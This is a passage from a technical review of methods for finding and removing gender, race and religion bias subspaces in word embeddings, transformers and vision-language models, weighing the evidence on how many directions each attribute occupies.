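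The scores are weak evidence in any case, because MAC doesn't compare groups with each other. If "church" has a cosine of −0.2 with "violent" and "mosque" has a cosine of 0.2, the distances are 1.2 and 0.8, and the average is 1, the ideal score. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, proved that MAC can miss bias in this way and can also report bias that isn't there. They also trained 330 versions of the language model BERT to have known gender biases. On average, MAC scores for individual occupations explained almost none of the variation in those biases.

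A test in the appendix of Manzini and colleagues' paper is more useful, because it varies only the rank. They repeated Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour test on professions, this time with each word's lean towards a religious group:

| Directions removed | "Jew" | "Christian" | "Muslim" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.767 | 0.925 | 0.858 |
| 1 | 0.795 | 0.835 | 0.774 |
| 2 | 0.718 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| 3 | 0.736 | 0.832 | 0.712 |

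Removing one direction lowered the correlation for "Christian" and "Muslim" but raised it for "Jew", as we would expect if that direction mostly separated "Christian" from "Muslim". Removing two directions lowered all three correlations, and removing a third made almost no difference, which fits $K-1 = 2$. However, the test partly builds in this result. It measures each religion's lean from the average of the three words, and three deviations from their average add up to zero, so they always lie in a plane. The correlations stayed above 0.7 at every rank, so most of the clustering survived, as it did for gender.

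Methods that handle one pair of groups at a time have the same problem as a single direction. *GRADIEND* (2025) presents a method that adjusts a language model's weights, and cautions that the Black–White version can't be expected to fully debias for race because it doesn't target "Asian". This method and most competing ones also had much weaker results for race and religion than for gender.

### Nationality and religion in an inference test

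Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) used one direction for nationality and two for religion in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*. They measured bias in the judgements of software that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, rather than in the distances between words. For example, "The evil person crashed a car" neither implies nor contradicts "The French person crashed a car", so the right answer is "neutral". They generated about 2.1 million such pairs for nationality and 1.1 million for religion.

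They estimated each subspace from eight words, using the first principal component for nationality and the first two for religion, and tested each one on other words. Removing the subspace from GloVe vectors raised the share of neutral answers from 76.0% to 88.7% for nationality and from 76.5% to 89.4% for religion. They checked that removing random directions had little effect for gender, but report no such check for nationality or religion.

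The directions changed with the word list. When Dev and colleagues compared the top direction from the eight words with the top direction from the full list, the cosine was 0.56 for nationality and 0.72 for religion. These figures overstate the agreement, because the full lists of 40 nationalities and 25 religious labels include the eight words. At a cosine of 0.56, removing one direction leaves the other with 83% of its length.

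The choice of words probably explains some of this. Five of the eight religious words are "baptist", "catholic", "christian", "methodist" and "protestant", so a direction estimated from them may largely reflect differences among Christians, or between Christians and everyone else. "Jew", "muslim" and "buddhist" appear only in the test list. For nationality, the averages of 40 groups could span as many as 39 dimensions, in which case removing one direction can't make them all equal. Removing it can still help if the bias runs mainly along one line, such as from countries that English-language writers praise to those they disparage.

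The drop in singular values would not have shown the instability. The second singular value for nationality was 45% of the first, a sharper drop than for gender (57%), yet the nationality direction changed more with the choice of words. For religion the figure was 71%, which is a reason to keep a second direction. The benefit of removing these subspaces did not carry over to ELMo, an earlier network that computes vectors from context, where removing the nationality or religion subspace from the first layer made the software's answers less neutral.

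### A subspace from group averages

Schröder and colleagues propose a score called SAME (Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings) that avoids choosing a rank. For groups numbered 0 to $n$, let $\hat a_i$ be the average of group $i$'s word vectors, each scaled to length 1. Group 0 serves as the default, and every other group contributes its difference from the default. To make the directions orthogonal, each difference loses whatever it shares with earlier directions:

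$$b_i' = (\hat a_i - \hat a_0) - \sum_{j<i} \big((\hat a_i - \hat a_0) \cdot b_j\big)\, b_j, \qquad b_i = \frac{b_i'}{\|b_i'\|}$$

The bias of a word $w$ is the length of the part of its direction that lies in this subspace:

$$\text{SAME}(w) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(w, b_i)^2}$$

In the triangle, with Christians as the default, the Jewish difference gives $b_1 = (1, 0)$. The Muslim difference is (0.5, 0.87), and subtracting its component along $b_1$ leaves (0, 0.87), which normalizes to $b_2 = (0, 1)$. A neutral word of length 1 with components of 0.3 and 0.4 along these directions scores 0.5.

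Schröder and colleagues warn that where differences overlap, the shared part is attributed entirely to the earlier direction. The individual cosines therefore depend on the order of the groups and on which group is the default, but the total does not, because any choice spans the same subspace. The total is zero only if the word is, on average, equally similar to every group, a comparison that MAC leaves out.

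SAME's weakness is that it gives every direction equal weight, however small the difference behind it. If three averages lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0.01), they are almost on a line, and the 0.01 may be noise. SAME still scales the remainder, (0, 0.01), up to (0, 1) and gives it the same weight as the first direction. An SVD of the same differences would give that direction a negligible singular value, so it is worth checking the singular values before using SAME's directions for removal.

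### Grammatical and social gender

In Spanish and French, nouns for objects have a grammatical gender. Word pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" differ in both grammatical gender and the gender of the person, so they can't be used to separate the two.

Suppose grammatical gender lies along the first axis and social gender along the second, and every masculine–feminine pair of words for people differs by (1, 1). The SVD finds one direction with a 100% share, and removing it makes the words in each pair identical. But masculine and feminine nouns for objects differ by (1, 0), and removing the same direction turns this difference into (0.5, −0.5). The masculine object nouns now lean towards women along the social axis, where they had no lean before. We can't detect the second property from the spectrum by collecting more pairs of words for people, because the two properties always change together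 in those pairs.

In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) separated grammatical gender from the gender of people by estimating the grammatical direction from nouns for objects alone. They placed about 6,000 nouns in each language, half masculine and half feminine, in short neutral sentences and computed the mean difference between the masculine and feminine nouns in the final layer of several transformers. They tested this direction by removing it from other object nouns and from 100 pairs of occupation words per language. Removing a good grammatical direction should close the gap between masculine and feminine object nouns while keeping the gap between "actor" and "actriz".

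In BETO, a Spanish model, removal closed 98% of the gap for objects and kept 92% of the gap for occupations. In the three models tested on French, it closed 97–99% of the object gap and kept 76–78% of the occupation gap. Averaged over all settings, including natural sentences from Wikipedia, removing the mean difference closed 93% and kept 82%, while removing the normal of a support vector machine closed 77% and kept 80%.

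Xiao and Li give conflicting descriptions of what they measured. In one place they say they measured the gaps along the direction they removed, but those gaps would then be exactly zero for both objects and occupations. The published scores fit only their other description, that they measured the gaps along a separate social gender direction. On that reading, most of the apparent social lean of Spanish and French objects comes from grammar, while most of the difference between words for men and women does not. That is good evidence for at least two directions, though the 8–24% drop in the gap for occupations suggests that they overlap.

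### Stereotypes and facts

English has a similar split between gender stereotypes and facts. A language model should continue "The king laughed because" with "he", but it shouldn't assume the gender of a salesperson. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to remove the stereotypes and keep the facts by editing the weights of Llama language models with a method called 2DAMA.

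2DAMA fills 11 sentence templates with 219 occupations to obtain the stereotype signal, and with 13 pairs such as king–queen to obtain the factual one. For each prompt, it computes the layer output that would make a gendered continuation most likely. It then uses an SVD to find directions that correlate with these outputs, and measures how much of each direction's correlation comes from stereotypes and how much from facts. It keeps directions where the stereotype part is very small relative to the factual part, and erases the others.

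In one layer of Llama 2 13B, the method erased 712 directions and kept 12. This removed 99.6% of the covariance with the stereotype signal and 69.4% of the covariance with the factual signal, so the 12 remaining directions accounted for almost a third of the factual covariance. Limisiewicz and colleagues conclude that factual gender occupies a few strong dimensions and stereotypes occupy many weak ones.

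LEACE needs only one direction for a label with two values. Here the target is a whole vector for every prompt, and its covariance with the activations can span hundreds of dimensions, so the number 712 doesn't mean that gender has hundreds of directions. The contrast between few and many directions may also partly reflect the word lists, since 219 occupations can vary in more ways than 26 words for kings, queens and the like.

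To see the effect on behaviour, they estimated how strongly a word's stereotypical and factual gender each influenced the model's choice between "he" and "she". Their results give the share of each influence that remained after editing, both for 2DAMA and for a version that makes no attempt to protect facts:

| Model | Stereotype left, unprotected | Fact left, unprotected | Stereotype left, 2DAMA | Fact left, 2DAMA |
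|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 49% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 47% | 53% | 63% |

2DAMA kept more of the facts in every model than the unprotected version did, but also more of the stereotypes. It clearly improved the balance between them only in Llama 2 13B, and in Llama 3 8B the unprotected version had the better ratio. The two signals differ in the model's activations, but they overlap enough that nobody has yet cleanly removed one without the other.

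### What she–he pairs leave out

"She" and "he" also differ in several properties. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) distinguish gender identity, gender expression and sex in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, and note that pronouns don't map neatly onto any of them. Language models tend to merge these properties. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) found that models associate male sex characteristics with "man" and female ones with "woman", and that larger models generally do so more strongly.

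A line from "he" to "she" can't represent people who are neither men nor women, except perhaps at its midpoint, and the vectors don't place them there. In the GloVe vectors that Monajatipoor's team trained on Wikipedia, "doctor" has a cosine of 0.809 with "man", 0.791 with "woman" and 0.037 with "nonbinary". Removing the she–he direction might close the 0.018 gap between "man" and "woman", but it would leave a gap of about 0.75 between those two words and "nonbinary".

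Adding "xe" to each she–he pair and keeping two directions wouldn't solve this. Wikipedia contained over 15 million uses of "he" and about 4,500 of "xe", and most uses of "xe" referred to a company of that name. The nearest neighbours of "xe" were strings such as "gtx" and "py", so the second direction would mostly separate common words from rare ones. Even with enough data, a single third category would treat many different identities as one, which Monajatipoor's team calls counterproductive and harmful.

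Language models also had trouble with these pronouns. Hossain and Dev (2023), in *MISGENDERED*, stated a person's pronouns and asked models to fill in a missing one. The models were right 34.2% of the time for gender-neutral pronouns such as "they" and 7.7% for newer ones such as "xe". *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) identified separate sets of neurons for feminine, masculine and gender-neutral language in two models. The method looks for neurons specific to each category, so it can't measure how many dimensions the three categories span, but the result suggests that neutral language is more than a midpoint between feminine and masculine.

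Combinations of attributes can require their own directions. Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, give the example of "hair weaves", which people stereotypically associate with African American women but not with African Americans or women in general. Three racial groups and two genders make six combinations, whose averages can span five dimensions. Gender accounts for one dimension, race for two, and effects that appear only in particular combinations for the other two. Removing the gender and race subspaces separately can leave those effects in place.

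Cheng and colleagues estimated a subspace for the six combinations from typical first names and found that its similarity to the gender and race subspaces was close to zero. They caution that the name lists were small, and noisy estimates would also give values near zero. Their method searches for a direction shared by the subspaces of the individual attributes. To support this, they plot the gender and race subspaces as planes in three dimensions and observe that the planes meet in a line, but any two different planes through the origin meet in a line in three dimensions.

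They also removed religion, race and gender one after another, and the MAC score improved most for the attribute they removed first. When religion came first, its score rose from 0.859 to 0.937, while the score for race fell from 0.892 to 0.888. When race came first, its score reached 0.929 and religion's only 0.868. MAC is a poor measure, but we would expect this kind of interference when subspaces overlap, since a later removal can bring back part of what an earlier one took out, as with Schmidt's two gender directions. With plain projection, the remedy is to combine all the directions into one subspace and remove it in a single step.

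## Bias subspaces inside transformer models

Ten gendered word pairs give ten paired differences in word embeddings, but they can give thousands in a transformer, because the vector for "she" changes with the sentence. A researcher has to choose which sentences to use and which layer, network component and tokens to take the vectors from.

For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds the outputs of its attention heads and of a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Researchers can remove directions from the residual stream or from a single head's output before it is added to the stream.

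The rank of a bias subspace depends on whether it is measured in the outputs of individual attention heads or in the residual stream. In BERT, each head outputs 64 numbers, and its own matrix turns them into a contribution to the 768-number stream. If gender shifts the outputs of 20 heads along one direction each, those shifts can point in 20 different directions in the stream.

Removing a bias direction is also less permanent in a transformer than in word embeddings. Later layers compute new vectors from what remains, and if other directions still encode gender, those layers can add gender information back along the removed direction. This is a reason to repeat the removal at several layers, as Chand and colleagues did in one of their methods.

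### From word pairs to sentence pairs

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, adapted hard debiasing to whole sentences. Their method, SENT-DEBIAS, starts from the ten gender pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, plus six sets of three religious words, such as "synagogue", "church" and "mosque". They searched Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit posts, dialogue from *Friends* and spoken opinion videos for sentences containing these words, then swapped in the counterparts. For example, a review about "his fans" is paired with a copy about "her fans". The Wikipedia articles alone supplied 13,750 sentence templates for these swaps.

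They assume that all sentences share one bias subspace and that estimating it well requires varied sentences. The subspace's rank is a setting of the method, but they don't give its value. Their appendix refers to "the gender direction" in ELMo, which suggests that they used a rank of one for gender.

Because nobody can list all gendered sentences, Liang and colleagues removed the subspace from every sentence, including ones like "she gave birth to me", and skipped the equalising step. This reduces the method to projection removal alone.

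Their printed formula has a version of the centring problem. Before running PCA, it subtracts from each sentence vector the average of its whole group, male or female. Suppose the male sentences are (1, 3) and (1, −3) and the female ones are (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), with gender on the first axis and topic on the second. The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Subtracting them leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3) in both groups, so PCA returns the topic direction. Subtracting the midpoint of each male-female pair with the same topic would have left (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and PCA would have returned the gender direction. The formula may be a misprint, since they present the method as an extension of hard debiasing, which subtracts the average of each pair.

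Liang and colleagues measured bias by applying WEAT to short sentences. Removing the bias subspace from pre-trained BERT reduced the average magnitude of the effect across six gender tests from 0.354 to 0.256. When they estimated the subspace from simple templates such as "This is…" instead of natural sentences, it fell only to 0.298. On one of the six tests, which measures the association of male words with career and female words with family, the effect went from 0.108 to −0.437, a larger bias in the opposite direction.

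The results were weaker for other models. Averaged in the same way, the published scores fell from 0.345 to 0.333 for ELMo and rose from 0.18 to 0.22 for a version of BERT trained further to judge grammar. Removing the subspace from BERT's vectors lowered scores on three language tasks by 0.7 to 3.6 points. Because WEAT is so noisy, these figures are modest support for the method, and they don't show whether a different rank would have worked better.

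### Coordinates and directions

In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (May 2026) traced how gender appears in a model as it learns. They trained a Dutch BERT from scratch on 508 books and saved copies along the way. For each copy, they trained a linear classifier to tell male from female words by their vectors, using words from 60 pairs and testing on words not used in training. Accuracy began at chance, exceeded 68% after two passes through the books, and levelled off above 92% after about 20.

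Klein and colleagues also trained classifiers on one coordinate at a time, out of the 768 in each vector. The best of these reached 77%, yet leaving out its coordinate hardly affected the classifier trained on all 768. They conclude that gender is distributed over many dimensions, and see this as agreeing with Ravfogel and colleagues' claim that it spans many directions.

The experiment rules out a single "gender unit" but not a single gender direction, because a direction can be spread across many coordinates. If all 768 entries of a direction are equal, deleting any one coordinate would barely weaken it, while projecting out the direction would remove it entirely. The classifier with 92% accuracy itself uses only one direction.

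Klein and colleagues then tested whether context could override a stereotype. They built 5,148 sentences like "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber") and checked which side of the gender direction the profession's vector fell on. The side matched the subject's gender far more often when the profession was stereotypical for that gender, and the general forms of job titles tended to fall on the male side even when the subject was a woman. The component along the direction therefore mixes the person's stated gender with the job's stereotype, and projection removal deletes both.

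### One direction in larger language models

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, acknowledge that gender can be multidimensional but assume that a model may encode it along one dimension. They gave eight models, with up to 13 billion parameters, sentences describing a person and asked which gender each sentence indicated. The score for a prompt $x$ is the difference between the probabilities of a female and a male answer:

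$$s_x = P_x(\text{female}) - P_x(\text{male})$$

The method labels prompts using the models' own answers, so it doesn't need pairs. Prompts with scores above 0.05 count as female, those below −0.05 as male, and the rest as neutral. Cyberey and colleagues took the activation at the last token of each prompt and subtracted the average for neutral prompts. They then averaged the results within each gender, giving more weight to prompts with stronger scores. Finally, they scaled both averages to length 1 and subtracted one from the other.

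This gives one candidate direction per layer. They kept the layer where the sign of an activation's component best matched the sign of its score on separate prompts, then changed the activations $h$ of all tokens at that layer:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

Here $v$ is the direction scaled to length 1. Setting $\lambda = -1$ gives projection removal, and $\lambda = -2$ reverses the sign of the component along $v$. The next table gives the root mean square of the scores before and after removal, with the ordinary mean difference for comparison.

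| Model | Before | Mean difference removed | Weighted direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Removing one direction cut the score by 97% in Mistral-Nemo-12B but by only 41% in OLMo-2-7B. The remainder in OLMo could lie along a second direction, or later layers could have rebuilt it from other information. Cyberey and colleagues did not test removing more than one direction, so we can't tell which.

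The score also counts correct answers as bias. Cyberey and colleagues replaced explicitly gendered words with neutral ones in half of the sentences, but most of the others still state the person's gender, so "female" is the correct answer when one of them describes a woman. A score near zero therefore means the model largely no longer outputs a gender, whether it would have come from a stereotype or from the sentence itself.

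The direction transferred imperfectly to another task, in which Qwen-1.8B filled in a missing pronoun. The components still correlated with the model's preferences (0.82), but most were positive, which is the female side, even for prompts where the model preferred a male pronoun. Removal sets every component to zero. If the neutral point for these prompts were 3, for example, zero would be on the male side, and removal would push the model towards male pronouns. Removal worked better after Cyberey and colleagues subtracted the average activation of some of the new prompts and increased the strength to $\lambda = -1.5$.

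This problem hardly arises when we compare two word vectors, because a shared offset cancels in their difference. But the next layer of a network responds to the value itself, and zero may have rarely occurred in training. That may be why the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers when Karvonen and Marks set the models' race and gender components to zero.

*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also uses a single vector, but adds it to the activations instead of projecting it out. The vector comes from 110 pairs of prompts written for the paper, each pair sharing a question but differing in the answer. For example, both prompts in a pair might say that a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old had a meeting and ask who forgot about it. One prompt ends with a stereotyped answer and the other with "not enough information". The vector is the mean difference between the paired prompts' activations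 at the last token, and the method adds it only when a classifier labels the current activation as biased.

On BBQ, a test of such questions, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 74.0% for Llama-2-13B and from 71.0% to 90.2% for Llama-3-8B. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences, the scores barely changed (from 70.9 to 69.5 and from 67.8 to 66.8). The 110 pairs cover eleven categories, including age, religion and disability, so the vector isn't a direction for any one attribute. It may mostly make models more likely to respond that a question can't be answered. Li and colleagues therefore have good evidence that one vector can change a behaviour, but this doesn't show that gender or race has one direction.

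### Side effects on other attributes

A method that removes gender can also change how a model treats religion or race. Chand and colleagues measured such side effects for four techniques in ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two of the techniques, "logit steering" and "activation patching", project out the single direction described earlier, estimated from pairs of short phrases. Logit steering does this at one layer and activation patching at five. The other two are a prompt asking the model to avoid bias and BiasEdit, which changes the model's weights.

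Each run targeted bias about gender, race, religion or profession, and Chand and colleagues then tested the model on all four. They used StereoSet, in which a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" has three possible continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that is unrelated. The language score $L$ is the percentage of items where the model prefers at least one of the first two to the unrelated sentence. The stereotype score $S$ is the percentage where it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. A combined score rewards both:

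$$\text{ICAT} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\; 100 - S)}{50}$$

A model with $L = 90$ and $S = 60$ scores 72. If debiasing lowers $S$ to 55 but also lowers $L$ to 75, the combined score drops to 67.5.

The combined score for the targeted attribute improved significantly in 20.6% of runs. For untargeted attributes, it worsened significantly in 31.5% of evaluations. Runs that targeted race, for instance, lowered the score for profession by an average of 3.20 points. Chand and colleagues attribute these declines to overlap between the attributes in the models' activations, and argue for testing every debiasing method on attributes it doesn't target.

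These percentages pool all four techniques, so they don't measure the harm from removing one direction. Chand and colleagues do report the targeted stereotype score separately for each technique. It fell in 35% of runs with logit steering and 42.5% with activation patching, compared with 45% for the prompt and 72.5% for BiasEdit. Random changes to the score would have lowered it in about half of the runs. So on this test, projecting out one direction didn't reliably reduce even the bias it targeted.

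Rank is only one possible reason for these results. The estimated direction may be poor. Chand and colleagues don't say how many phrase pairs they used, and they took the direction from the final layer but removed it at earlier ones. StereoSet is also a noisy measure. It has only 78 items about religion, so one changed answer moves the religion stereotype score by 1.3 points. Chand and colleagues didn't remove random directions for comparison, which would have helped to distinguish overlap between attributes from general damage. They also didn't vary the rank, so we don't know whether removing more directions would have reduced the side effects or made them worse.

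### Five directions in image and text vectors

In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (CVPR 2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for removing several directions. They study vision-language models such as CLIP, which turn images and texts into vectors in the same space so that software can find the photograph closest to a caption.

SFID, an earlier method, picks the 100 coordinates (out of 512) that best predict an attribute and replaces them with neutral values. After this replacement, a linear classifier could still tell the gender of people in photographs with 94.0% accuracy, down from 94.7%. As in the Dutch model, the information is spread across many coordinates.

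Their own method, SPD, finds directions with INLP, the repeated training of classifiers described earlier, and projects them out. It then adds back a constant, the average component of photographs a classifier was least sure about. This keeps the vectors near a neutral point instead of at zero. In an image-classification test, the constant raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points and barely changed the gap between groups.

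Zhao and colleagues measured how accurately a new linear classifier could predict each attribute after SPD had removed 1, 5 or 10 directions for it:

| Attribute | Groups | Original | 1 removed | 5 removed | 10 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 94.7% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| Race | 7 | 71.4% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| Age | 9 | 60.2% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% |

They conclude that the information isn't concentrated in one direction. We would expect this for race and age, which have seven and nine groups. The accuracy for age may stop falling at about 30% simply because that is the largest age group's share.

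For gender, the table doesn't support the conclusion, because the first direction comes from a classifier and may lie far from the mean difference. *Inside the Unfair Judge*, the study of models that grade answers, reports an average cosine of 0.62 between two such directions in a language model's activations. At that angle, removing the classifier's direction leaves the mean difference with 78% of its length. By the LEACE theorem, removing the mean difference would leave gender linearly guarded in the data used to compute that difference. Zhao and colleagues don't report that comparison.

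The effect of removing ten directions on accuracy for the other attributes depended heavily on which attribute was removed. Removing ten gender directions left the accuracies for race and age within half a percentage point of their original values. Removing ten age directions cut accuracy from 71.4% to 30.8% for race and from 94.7% to 55.5% for gender. Removing five age directions left race at 69.6% and gender at 94.0%. Zhao and colleagues used five directions in their other tests.

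They also varied the rank in a practical task, searching for photographs with gender-neutral captions. Skew measures how far the groups' shares among the top 100 results depart from their shares in the whole collection, and is zero when they match. The results are for a version of CLIP called ResNet-50:

| Directions removed | Skew | Correct image ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.188 | 57.2% |
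| 1 | 0.161 | 57.1% |
| 3 | 0.153 | 57.0% |
| 5 | 0.118 | 57.0% |
| 7 | 0.117 | 55.5% |
| 10 | 0.117 | 55.3% |

Removing five directions looks like the best choice, since removing more lowers accuracy without reducing the skew. But the skew varied a lot across the ten runs (standard deviations of about 0.1). If the runs are independent, the difference between removing one direction and removing five is only about one standard error. The results in the table are a reason to try several directions, but they are far from conclusive.

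Another comparison casts doubt on classifier accuracy as a measure of success. Zhao and colleagues had three models sort photographs into 52 occupations and measured how much more often the models assigned each occupation to one demographic group than to another. SPD reduced the average gap in all three models. In ResNet-50, the gap fell from 11.08 to 9.55 with SPD and to 9.63 with SFID. In the other two models, SFID was also within about 0.2 of SPD, well inside the standard deviation of about 0.8. SFID was therefore about as effective at this task as SPD, which removes a whole subspace, even though SFID had left gender almost perfectly readable in the earlier test.

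Zhao and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% across four measures of fairness, but much of the bias remained in generated images. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced ten images of people in each profession, and the more common gender in each set made up 83.3% of the images before SPD and 78.7% after. If each image were equally likely to show a man or a woman, that figure would be about 62%.

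### Four directions in each of twenty heads

Jahan's method, ROBIN, published in July 2026, removes a subspace of rank four from selected attention heads. It ranks the heads, then changes the outputs of the top 20.

The ranking uses the WinoBias sentence pairs described earlier. For each sentence, Jahan computes how confident the model is in the pronoun, and then how strongly a small change in a head's attention weights would affect that confidence. Let $g_h^{(i)}$ be the size of this gradient for head $h$ on sentence $i$. Jahan averages the sizes and their squares over all the sentences, $2N$ in total for $N$ pairs:

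$$G_h = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i} g_h^{(i)}, \qquad C_h = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i} \big(g_h^{(i)}\big)^2$$

$G_h$ is high for heads that respond steadily across many sentences, and $C_h$ gives extra weight to heads that respond strongly to a few sentences. Jahan standardizes each score across heads, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and adds the two.

Neither average compares the two sentences in a pair, so a head that helps predict pronouns in general can rank as high as one that favours "he" for doctors. It is therefore important not to delete whole heads, and Jahan's second stage is designed to avoid doing so.

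For each selected head, Jahan estimates the four directions from up to 400 paired differences and projects them out. In BERT, that leaves 60 of the head's 64 dimensions. Jahan notes that the differences occupy several directions but doesn't give the singular values, so we can't compare them with the one-direction benchmark.

The main measure of bias is the average gap between a model's confidence in the two versions of a sentence, multiplied by 100. BERT predicts the pronouns with all of them hidden, so its input is the same for both versions. For a sentence with one pronoun, the gap is the difference between the probabilities of, for example, "he" and "she" in the same blank. Jahan also measured language-modelling loss on Wikipedia text. A lower loss is better, but the BERT and GPT-2 models use different formulas for it, so their values aren't comparable.

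For comparison, Jahan zeroed the whole output of 20 heads, chosen by $G_h$ alone or by $C_h$ alone. The table shows the better choice for each model. DistilBERT and DistilGPT-2 are smaller, distilled versions of BERT and GPT-2, with half as many heads.

| Model | Gap: original | Gap: heads zeroed | Gap: ROBIN | Loss: original | Loss: heads zeroed | Loss: ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
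| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.18 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 250.00 | 135.29 |

ROBIN more than halved the gap in three models and reduced it by 36% in GPT-2. The loss fell slightly in BERT and rose by 6% to 7% in the others. Zeroing whole heads cut the gap more than ROBIN did in the two distilled models, but nearly doubled their loss. The choice of heads probably doesn't explain these differences, since the three rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads in every model.

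The evidence for the subspace is strongest in BERT. Removing four directions per head reduced the gap slightly more than removing all 64, so those four seem to account for most of the heads' effect on the gap in this test. In DistilGPT-2, the other directions also contributed to the gap.

The gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" can shrink even if the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 10%, a gap of 50 percentage points. If an intervention halves both, the gap falls to 25 points, but "he" is still six times as likely. Some of ROBIN's effect could therefore come from making models worse at predicting pronouns. The loss on Wikipedia text might barely change if so, because it averages over all kinds of words. Reporting the ratio of the two probabilities would show how much ROBIN changes the balance between the pronouns.

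Jahan acknowledges several other weaknesses. Jahan used the same WinoBias pairs to rank the heads, estimate the subspaces and test the result, so ROBIN may work better on those sentences than on new ones. On StereoSet, a different test, ROBIN produced no consistent improvement across models and categories. In BERT, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, the overall stereotype score moved slightly further from the ideal of 50, for example from 60.2 to 61.7 in GPT-2. The results are averages over three runs, without error ranges. Jahan didn't test larger models or models trained to follow instructions, so ROBIN's effect on current chatbots is unknown.

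The choice of $r = 4$ is also hard to assess. Jahan tried ranks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on BERT, chose 4 and used it for all four models, but doesn't report the scores for the other ranks. One direction per head might have done nearly as well. The experiments lack a control with random directions. Zeroing a head removes 16 times as many dimensions as ROBIN does, so we would expect it to do more damage to the model even if ROBIN's four directions were arbitrary.

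### A control with random directions

*Inside the Unfair Judge*, also from July 2026, does include such a control. The researchers added misleading cues to answers that language models were grading from 1 to 10, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. They estimated a direction from the resulting change in activations, then added it to the activations for answers without a cue. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for the reviewer cue shifted scores by 3.43 points, while random vectors of the same length shifted them by 0.31 on average. Across six kinds of cue, the estimated direction had 6 to 11 times the effect of a random one.

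A second control used directions estimated for other kinds of cue. For the reviewer cue, these directions shifted scores by 1.38 points on average, so part of the effect is common to different biases and part is specific to each. Subtracting a cue's own direction from answers that contained the cue removed 52% to 62% of the score shift for the three cues tested.

One direction therefore had a large effect here, although the activation changes varied along several. At layer 25, the first principal component accounts for 39–47% of the variance, and the first three to five together account for 83–89%. These shares exclude any shift common to all the examples. A study of debiasing should report both how the differences are spread across directions and the effect of removing one direction.

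The figures don't apply to gender or race. The biases are mostly errors of judgement, such as trusting an answer because it cites a source or claims careful revision. Only one of the seven kinds of cue mentions the author's social identity, and its negative version includes descriptions such as "provided by an extremist". But the control would be easy to apply to demographic bias. For ROBIN, it would mean removing four random directions from each of the same 20 heads and comparing the gap and the loss with Jahan's results.
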